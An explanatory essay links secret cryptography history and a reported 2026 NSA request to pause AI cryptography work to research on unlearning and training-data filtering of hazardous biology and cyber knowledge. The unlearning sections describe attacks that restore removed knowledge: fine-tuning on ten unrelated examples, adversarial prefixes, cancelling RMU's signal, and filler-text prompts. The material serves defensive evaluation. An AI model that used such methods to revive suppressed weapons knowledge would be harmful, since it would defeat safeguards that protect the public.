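The mathematician James Ellis worked at GCHQ in the 1960s, when the armed forces were struggling to manage huge quantities of secret keys. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone thought secure communication without a shared secret was impossible, so there was "no incentive to look". Then he came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report whose unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and subtract it at their own end. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, yet the caller would need no key. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether written messages could be secured in a similar way, and he proved within minutes that they could.

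His proof used three tables, far too large to build. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table to get x, and sends x to the other person. That person looks up x and the message p in the second table and sends back the result, z. The recipient then looks up z and k in the third table to get p. An eavesdropper can have all three tables and see x and z, but cannot find p without k, as long as the tables are random enough to prevent anyone from working backwards.

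Ellis circulated the proof inside GCHQ in January 1970. He considered himself weak at number theory and left others to find a practical version. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, in which the recipient multiplies two large primes and sends out only the product. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described almost the same method, now called RSA, in April 1977.

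A toy example of RSA uses the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The recipient publishes 33 and the power 3. To send the number 4, someone cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient uses the two primes to calculate a second power, 7, that undoes the first. The recipient then raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original number. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.

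Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, wrote up another scheme in January 1974. He later thought of a simpler one, in which two people agree on a secret key by exchanging numbers that anyone may see. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published an almost identical scheme in November 1976. They had proposed the general idea of public-key cryptography at a conference that June.

They did not know about the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ first disclosed the work in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. His acceptance matters because the early dates come from GCHQ's own papers.

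### What IBM knew about DES

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The cipher IBM designed became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, revealed that by 1974 they had secretly known of differential cryptanalysis, a general technique for breaking ciphers, and had built DES to resist it.

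IBM published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, the team concluded that publishing the reasons would reveal the technique, and the United States would lose an advantage over other countries. Many outsiders suspected that IBM was hiding a deliberate weakness.

Coppersmith was defending his own work, but independent evidence supports his account. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), Biham and Shamir found that almost any structural change to DES made it much weaker, which would be unlikely if the designers had not known what they were defending against.

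Outsiders rediscovered the technique in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the ideas on FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Eli Biham and RSA co-inventor Adi Shamir began their own work that year. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir published soon after. Biham and Shamir write that IBM's team kept the secret for 18 years, but they count up to IBM's admission, which came only after the rediscovery.

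### How long each idea stayed secret

| Idea | Known in secret | Published openly | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public-key cryptography in principle | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption with two primes (Cocks, then RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange (Williamson, then Diffie and Hellman) | Between January 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months |
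| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | At least 16 years |

The range for key exchange is wide because Williamson did not write up the simpler scheme until August 1976, two months after Diffie and Hellman presented the general idea. Ellis says Williamson thought of it much earlier but gives no date.

Nobody leaked the four results in the table, so the rediscoverers derived them independently. The table is a biased sample because it can include only secrets that came out. Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, and he refused to say. If agencies still hold methods from the 1970s that nobody outside has found, the typical delay is longer than in these four cases.

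### Why the delays differ

Demand for public-key cryptography was growing quickly outside government. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ never understood what it had. Soldiers get their keys through the chain of command and rarely need to send secret messages to strangers, whereas businesses do so constantly. Schneier goes too far in saying that the British did not see a use in managing keys, since Ellis started from that problem. But he is probably right that the military felt less need for a solution. The first military device to use public-key cryptography, a secure telephone, did not appear until the 1980s.

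The number of people working on a problem also seems to matter. GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof to a practical method of encryption. After Diffie and Hellman made the idea public, outsiders reached RSA in ten months. This is a single comparison, and luck may explain some of the difference, but a public problem can reach any mathematician with the right skills. Outsiders also found things the agency had missed. Ellis concedes that nobody at GCHQ had anticipated one family of public-key schemes, which Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented in 1977, although it turned out to be weak. According to Schneier, the British had not thought of digital signatures either.

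The slow rediscovery of differential cryptanalysis is harder to explain by the number of researchers. *Data Encryption Standard*, a history from the US standards agency NIST, credits DES with doing more than anything else to galvanise codebreaking research, because people finally had an algorithm to study. Researchers studied DES for over a decade without publishing differential cryptanalysis.

The most likely reason is that the designers of DES had protected it against this technique, so the obvious experiments on it would have shown little. Researchers worked out several of the secret design rules from the published cipher, but those rules did not quickly lead them to the reason behind them. Biham and Shamir say that FEAL, which lacked the same protection, prompted the first version of their work. Studying a cipher without that protection may have helped more than another decade of work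 on DES would have.

Clues cannot be the whole explanation, because Diffie and Hellman had fewer than Ellis. The US government had classified the Bell report that inspired him. Diffie and Hellman also had no proof that a solution existed, whereas the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment knew from the start that a bomb would work. Four cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

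### Attempts to restrain open research

IBM agreed to keep quiet, but university researchers were harder to control. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned the professional body that published much of the new work that researchers who published there might be breaking arms-export law. Hellman still presented results at a conference that October. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months after protests. The NSA then settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send it their papers before publication.

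By the 1990s the ideas were in textbooks, so governments concentrated on controlling products. American rules classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the government obtain the keys. Few people bought it. In Britain, GCHQ pressed ministers before the 1997 election to outlaw public-key encryption unless the government held everyone's private keys, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*. The American campaign failed, and Washington lifted most of its export limits in 2000.

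### The NSA's request to AI companies

In 2026, when AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures, the NSA again tried to slow cryptographic research. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the government since the summer. The companies were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics that protects encrypted data. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work.

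The secret lasted for months. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

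The statement does not mention a pause, and VandeHei was unsure whether every company had agreed to one. But Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published on 7 December, cites two unnamed people who say all three companies had stopped. Anthropic had been waiting since October, according to one of them, and Google's research had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules. One of the sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work, much as the physicists at Livermore needed clearances for their own ideas.

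Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making them too (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She has a commercial interest in the field, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI quoted her argument approvingly in their statement, although both had reportedly paused the research. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds.

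The earlier rediscoveries support Goldwasser's claim that others will make the same discoveries, but they do not show that a delay is useless. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, so even a delay of three years and four months, the time between Cocks's discovery and RSA, would give them ample time. Slower organisations would need longer.

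Expecting a delay of that length now looks optimistic. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, although it is unclear from their statement whether they found the same ones. A source in the Reuters story said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to cryptography, the pause would have used up about two thirds of the lead.

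The public warning may shorten the delay further, because every capable research group has known since 2 December that there are weaknesses to find. Ellis's colleagues had not looked for public-key cryptography because they thought it impossible, and General Groves believed that the atomic bomb's great secret was that it worked. The government could hardly have avoided revealing that the weaknesses exist, because few organisations will replace encryption that seems to work unless someone tells them why.

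## Removing knowledge from a trained language model

In the historical cases, most of the excluded people had not yet learned what others were withholding, whereas a developer who uses unlearning starts with a model that has already trained on the dangerous text. Since 2024, researchers have often measured the success of unlearning with a benchmark called WMDP and compared new methods with an older method called RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses both.

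### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced both WMDP and RMU. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. An early version of the paper had 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668.

A public test cannot safely contain instructions for a weapon, so the questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it. To check whether these questions are a good substitute, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. The model they tested scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

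Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. Researchers usually take the option the model rates most probable as its answer, so a model can't lower its score by refusing to answer. A low score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge, but a high score doesn't show that it could help someone build a weapon, which also requires the ability to combine facts into a working plan. Researchers use MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, to see what else the model has lost.

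### How RMU works

Each layer of a language model represents every token of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes these lists to the next layer. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model to scramble the activations when the text is dangerous and to preserve them otherwise.

The developer picks one layer and a random direction, u, which stays fixed throughout. Then the developer fine-tunes the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. The loss has two parts:

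- Forget loss: the average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the tokens of dangerous text
- Retain loss: the average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over the tokens of harmless text

h_new is a token's activations in the model being changed, and h_old is its activations in the original model. c sets how large the scrambled activations should be. The total loss is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, so a larger α protects harmless knowledge more strongly.

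For example, suppose activations had only two numbers and a word in a dangerous paper produced (3, 1). If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the target is (6, 8), and the forget loss for that word is (3 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 58. Training reduces this loss by pushing (3, 1) towards (6, 8). The retain loss starts at zero, because the model has not changed yet, and grows if the activations for harmless text change.

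The later layers can do nothing useful with (6, 8), so the model answers dangerous questions with gibberish. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a 2024 research note by Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, describes RMU's effect as flooding the model with "junk".

Li and colleagues used biology papers and cybersecurity documents as the dangerous text, and Wikipedia articles as the harmless text. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability. With Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7 to 31.2 percent and the cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.2 percent, while the average MMLU score fell by only one point. But scores on introductory virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the material being unlearned, dropped sharply.

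The first robustness tests were encouraging. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the answers from the model's activations, but the classifiers did barely better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer. On a larger model, the search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps before unlearning, but after unlearning it had found nothing in 2,500 steps. However, they noted that RMU changes only three layers and "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They focused mainly on companies that keep their weights private and can apply unlearning just before giving users access. For open-weight models, they left relearning as an unsolved problem.

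### Testing whether the knowledge has left the weights

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a strict definition of removal, under which the weights after unlearning have zero mutual information with the removed fact. For example, if unlearning had fully removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, nobody could tell from the new weights whether the original model had learned 1948 or 1949.

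Nobody can directly measure whether knowledge remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger tested for it indirectly. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts that are little help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Then they fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. If the model improved on those 157, the knowledge was probably still in its weights.

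The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For facts from pre-training, the rate was at least 88 percent with all three unlearning methods tested (RMU, training on wrong answers, and a technique that makes the unwanted text less probable), as long as the unlearning had done little harm to other knowledge. Even when RMU was strong enough to wreck the model's other knowledge, accuracy on the removed facts was still high after retraining.

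The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60 percent and the unlearned one gets back to 53, the recovery rate is 88 percent. But the model has regained only 28 of the 35 points above chance, or 80 percent, which is still most of the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented facts. They made up names and birthdays, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and then removed them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35 percent for the other two methods, which is probably not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easier to undo. If they are right, tests on invented facts make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pre-training. This result comes from only one dataset,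 but many unlearning studies rely on invented facts.

They also used the birthdays to check the method. A model that had never learned any of them was trained on some and scored at most 31.2 percent on the rest, so the training itself taught it very little about the birthdays in the test.

### Ten unrelated examples

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined how little further training was needed to bring the knowledge back. It compared RMU, NPO (which treats the dangerous answers as examples of what not to write) and ordinary refusal training. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4 percent on the WMDP biology questions.

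| Protection | Biology score with protection (%) | After fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.0 |

The ten examples came from the retain domain and contained none of the removed material, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model the answers to 1,273 biology questions. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely. By this measure RMU was slightly weaker than refusal training, which unlearning is supposed to improve on.

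Łucki and colleagues also recovered knowledge without changing the weights. They found a prefix that raised the RMU model's biology score to 53.9 percent when added to the questions. Cancelling the scrambling signal inside the model raised the score to 64.7 percent, marginally above the original model's score. Arditi and Chughtai had earlier tried a simpler way of cancelling the signal, which recovered about 71 percent of the lost biology score and 45 percent of the lost cybersecurity score. They took the unrecovered part as a sign that RMU also did some deeper unlearning. For biology, the result from Łucki and colleagues suggests that the simpler method had just missed some of the signal.

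RMU does better against ordinary prompts. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested eight methods and found RMU robust. Another method, ELM, failed when the prompt included Hindi filler text, which raised accuracy to 57.3 percent. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* classes RMU as erasure. The prefix that Łucki and colleagues found is evidence against that classification, although they needed full access to the model to find it.

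### Why harmless training revives removed knowledge

Relearning can also happen by accident, when someone fine-tunes an unlearned model for a legitimate purpose. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that training on public medical articles could lead an unlearned model to produce harmful output again. In another experiment, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters.

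Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that related text has much less of an advantage in restoring unlearned knowledge than an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested. BLUR's training sets differed in size, so some models had received more training than others. When the team gave every model the same number of training steps and recorded its best score, most of the advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about the books.

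Yoon and colleagues suspected that the form of the sentences used in retraining mattered more than their subject. They took a model that had learned about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them, retrained it, and tested whether it could again give the ten authors' full names. One training set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, so its sentences were much more like the test questions.

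Training on questions about different authors consistently brought back more names than training on questions about the same authors, even though the latter could contain the names the model was failing to give. In one case, questions about different authors brought back names within a few training steps, while questions about the same authors brought back none. It seems that the model had mostly stopped answering a certain form of question, and that practice with that form was enough to make it answer again. However, these authors were invented, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that knowledge from pre-training may behave differently.

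Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on activations in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Activations have thousands of dimensions but vary mostly along a few directions, just as people's body measurements vary mostly with overall size. The paper calls these few directions dominant components and the rest minor components. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mainly shifts activations along the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90 percent of that shift but much less of any shift along the minor components.

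Their theory gives an approximate formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses along a given component:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that component, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant (unrelated to the c in RMU). If c·σ²·T is 3 for a dominant component, relearning reverses 95 percent of the change. For a minor component with a hundredth of the variance, the same training reverses about 3 percent. The formula relies on a simplified model of training and assumes that the attacker's text varies along the same dominant components as the removed text, which is plausible because many texts share them.

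Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) found in *Distance Is Not Enough* that how far unlearning moves a model's weights from their original values is a poor predictor of robustness. Random damage, for instance, moves the weights a long way without removing anything in particular. They proposed a score that is high when the changes fall on weights that matter much more for the forget domain than for the retain domain.

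Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation with relearning was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for Chen and colleagues' score. (At −1, models with higher values would always relearn less.) Chen and colleagues had designed one of the unlearning methods around the same principle as the score. Without that method, the correlations were −0.10 for distance and −0.74 for the score, so the score's advantage does not depend on it. But the score mainly separates methods that change selected weights from methods that change nearly all weights a little, and it is much less useful for comparing methods in the second group.

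They expect this because fine-tuning can change a weight only if the training text activates the part of the network that feeds into it. Harmless text therefore has little effect on weights that matter only for the removed subject, so changes to those weights survive. Xiao and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the dominant components are the ones that most texts share. If a developer suppresses a subject by changing parts of the network that the model uses for everything, almost any later training can change them back.

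### Defences and what they still allow

Each of these explanations suggests a defence. Yoon and colleagues rephrase the material in many sentence forms before unlearning it. They report that this suppresses relearning, speeds up forgetting and does less damage to general ability.

Xiao and colleagues' technique, MCU, directs unlearning towards the minor components. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's method on Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 65.1 percent on MMLU. MLP Breaking is another way of scrambling activations. CIR is an earlier technique that removes the dominant components from each training update.

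| Subject and method | Before unlearning (%) | After unlearning (%) | After relearning (%) | MMLU after unlearning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| Biology, MLP Breaking | 64.0 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| Biology, MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.0 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| Biology, MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
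| Cybersecurity, MLP Breaking | 57.6 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| Cybersecurity, MLP Breaking + CIR | 57.6 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| Cybersecurity, MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

After relearning, the full combination leaves the biology score barely above guessing and the cybersecurity score about seven points above guessing. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU to RMU without CIR lowered the scores after relearning by only about a point, which makes MCU look like a refinement. This doesn't count against the theory, because CIR also steers the changes away from the dominant components. Xiao and colleagues found similar gains on two other model families. They acknowledge that defending against specially crafted prompts may take additional measures.

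Chen and colleagues set to zero the weights that matter most for the forget domain relative to the retain domain. On a 14-billion-parameter model, this lowered the cybersecurity score from 58.3 to 42.9 percent, and further training on harmless text did not raise it. After RMU on the same model, such training raised the score from 47.9 to 55.2 percent. But 42.9 percent is still well above guessing, so pruning had removed less than half of the targeted knowledge. Pruning also lowered the MMLU score by 12 points, so it seems to do too much damage to general ability for most practical uses.

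### Evidence on whether the knowledge remains

These experiments suggest that most unlearning by further training changes a model's access to knowledge and leaves much of the knowledge in place. The best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared an unlearned model with one that never learned the subject. They gave both the same further training, on a mixture of removed and ordinary examples about invented authors, and measured how much of the removed text each could reproduce before and after. At the smaller of the two model sizes they tested, the RMU model's score rose from 0.105 to 0.742, while the score of the model that never learned the subject rose from 0.064 to 0.071. The new training data alone can't explain a difference that large.

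Unlearning can leave traces in image classifiers too. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) found that unlearned classifiers could still recognise slightly altered versions of some removed pictures when retrained models could not. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single internal feature stopped the language model Gemma 3 from writing French but not from understanding it.

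Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, object that some tests teach the model substantial new information, so knowledge that appears to be recovered may be newly learned. This objection is strong against any test that trains on the removed material and has no control. It is weaker against Deeb and Roger, who tested on facts separate from those used in retraining, and hardly applies to retraining on ten unrelated examples. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure how slowly a model relearns by adding up its excess error during retraining. A low total can indicate that traces of the old knowledge remained.

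The strongest evidence against the view that unlearning only blocks access is Xiao and colleagues' biology result. After relearning, their model scored 26.4 percent, as one would expect if the knowledge were gone. However, Deeb and Roger warned that their relearning test might miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. Xiao and colleagues deliberately changed the minor components, which they believe store information specific to individual examples, so their method may have hidden the facts in the way this test is least able to detect. A much longer relearning test that compared the model with one that never learned the subject would be more convincing.

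### Distillation into a fresh model

A developer could also avoid passing on the hidden knowledge by using distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. The new model would start from random weights and learn only from the unlearned model's outputs. Any knowledge that never appears in those outputs should then stay in the old weights, which the developer need not release. Distillation would in effect turn suppression into removal, provided the suppression was good enough, since the new model can learn any dangerous facts that still appear in the outputs.

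Distillation is expensive because it requires another large training run, with the old model producing answers throughout. A smaller new model would be cheaper to train but probably less capable. For a leading system, distillation could cost nearly as much as pre-training, and a developer willing to pay that much could instead filter the data and train again from scratch.

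## Filtering knowledge out before training

Filtering avoids the main weakness of unlearning, which is that suppressed knowledge can stay in the model for later training to uncover. A filtered model should hold no such knowledge, so its tamper resistance depends on the effort needed to teach it the subject. Researchers can measure this only by training at least two models from scratch, one with the unwanted material and one without, so most of the evidence comes from small models.

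Four recent studies filtered knowledge out of training data, three for language models and one for models of proteins. In all four, filtering clearly weakened the unwanted ability and did little harm to most other abilities. But estimates of how much data it takes to teach a model the filtered knowledge range from about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, to about a billion.

### Removing whole documents

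The study with the largest language models is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each and tried to keep the biology that WMDP tests out of the training data.

To build the filter, the team had another language model pick out technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted topics, producing a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The "strong" filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a short final stage that used more specialised text. The "weak" filter was the same in the main stage. In the final stage, a classifier (a small model trained to recognise the unwanted topics) checked the flagged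 documents, and the team discarded only 5 percent.

The blocklist tends to remove too much. In one test it caught 98 percent of the documents it should have caught, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even the most computationally intensive version of the filter added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

The team also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also added a second test, in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others.

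| Training data | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed (%) | Answers rated separately (%) | MMLU (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to about chance on the second test. On the first, they stayed 9 or 10 points above chance, so they either kept some relevant knowledge or had other ways to guess. The team trained the unfiltered model only far enough to score 50 percent on the original questions, so it was not an expert either.

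The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on two passes through 24,453 papers about the unwanted topics, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. *Deep Ignorance* describes the filtered models as resistant for up to 10,000 steps, but the attack ended there, so fully recovering the knowledge may take more training.

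When the team fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary, unrelated Wikipedia text, their scores on the removed topics did not improve. The same training quickly broke the protection in models that used circuit breaking, which scrambles activations much as RMU does. In the unlearning experiments, ten unrelated examples had restored most of the biology score. The contrast is good evidence that a filtered model has few traces of the removed knowledge to recover.

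The team tried to strengthen the filter by rewriting the unwanted papers with false information and mixing them into the final stage of training, hoping that false information would be harder to overwrite than a gap in knowledge. The false papers gave no reliable protection and often raised the models' scores. The team suspects that any biological-sounding text helps a model guess.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this is because precise facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas a model needs no special information to be abusive or go along with a harmful request.

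In a University of Oxford announcement, co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, acknowledging that 300 million tokens is not very much and that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost. It relies more on the difficulty of finding good training text, citing the high cost of making WMDP. That argument is weaker for published knowledge. The papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. Part of the $200,000 spent on WMDP also went to writing test questions, which an attacker would not need.

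### Removing single words

Unwanted knowledge also turns up in documents about other subjects. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, trained on English documents but learned some French from phrases quoted in them. A filter that removes whole documents must either let such fragments through or throw away a lot of harmless text with them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from documents and kept the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve everything else, including biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

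Deciding which tokens are medical is the hard part, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can describe, and chose 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Labelling the whole training set this way would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a small classifier on it to label the rest.

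They tried two ways of using the labels. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token in the input with a blank marker.

To compare the methods, they measured how well each model predicted medical text. The usual measure is the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. They then converted the difference in loss into a difference in computing. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of computing C reaches some loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with a smaller amount C′:

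slowdown = C / C′

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The second figure means that the model with medical tokens removed predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing. The exact figure is uncertain. If training data grows in proportion to model size, the largest model used only about 870 times as much computing as the smallest, so the figure seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the study.

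The other tests also suggest a large effect. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Their written answers to health questions were often nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Scores outside medicine hardly changed, except for a slight drop in biology.

Token removal also resisted fine-tuning better than document filtering did. Rathi and Radford trained each model on PubMed articles until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took about 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Loss masking took 3 times as many, and document filtering only 1.5 times. In this test, document filtering was barely more durable than unlearning with RMU, which is hard to reconcile with the results of *Deep Ignorance*.

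Filtering depends on accurate labels. Even the best classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11 percent of tokens, and adding a few more labeling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more borderline text. This somewhat reduces the model's general ability, though a large enough model can recover much of it from the remaining text.

Models trained with medical tokens filtered out still seem able to learn which medical questions to refuse, although some researchers had worried that a model ignorant of a subject could not recognise such questions. After the same refusal training, these models refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

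### Training against the removed text

A developer who has collected the unwanted documents can do more than discard them. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of them to train the model in the wrong direction. Their method interrupts ordinary training from time to time with a step that raises the loss on medical text instead of lowering it:

- Ordinary step: θ ← θ − η·∇L(kept text)
- Suppression step: θ ← θ + c·η·∇L(medical text)

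Here θ is the weights, η is the step size, and ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The constant c sets the strength of the suppression and was 5 for the smaller models and 3 for the largest. The optimisers used in practice are more elaborate. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most strongly medical documents, up to 20 percent of all training tokens. They took one suppression step after every 50 ordinary steps, using only the most strongly medical quarter of the removed text.

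They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives how many million tokens this took. They applied RMU to models already trained on filtered data.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and RMU | Document filtering and suppression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
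| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, recovering the knowledge took about 20 times as many resources after suppression during training as after filtering alone, and 9 times as many as after token filtering. Suppression made the model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering alone did, but hardly changed its ability to predict general text.

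The advantage looks smaller on questions about medicine. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their two largest models well past the point in the table, to 0.08 percent of the original training, and measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answers to medical questions. The suppressed models still did worse than the document-filtered ones, as intended. But by the end they did about as well as the token-filtered models, so suppression had no lasting advantage over token filtering on this test.

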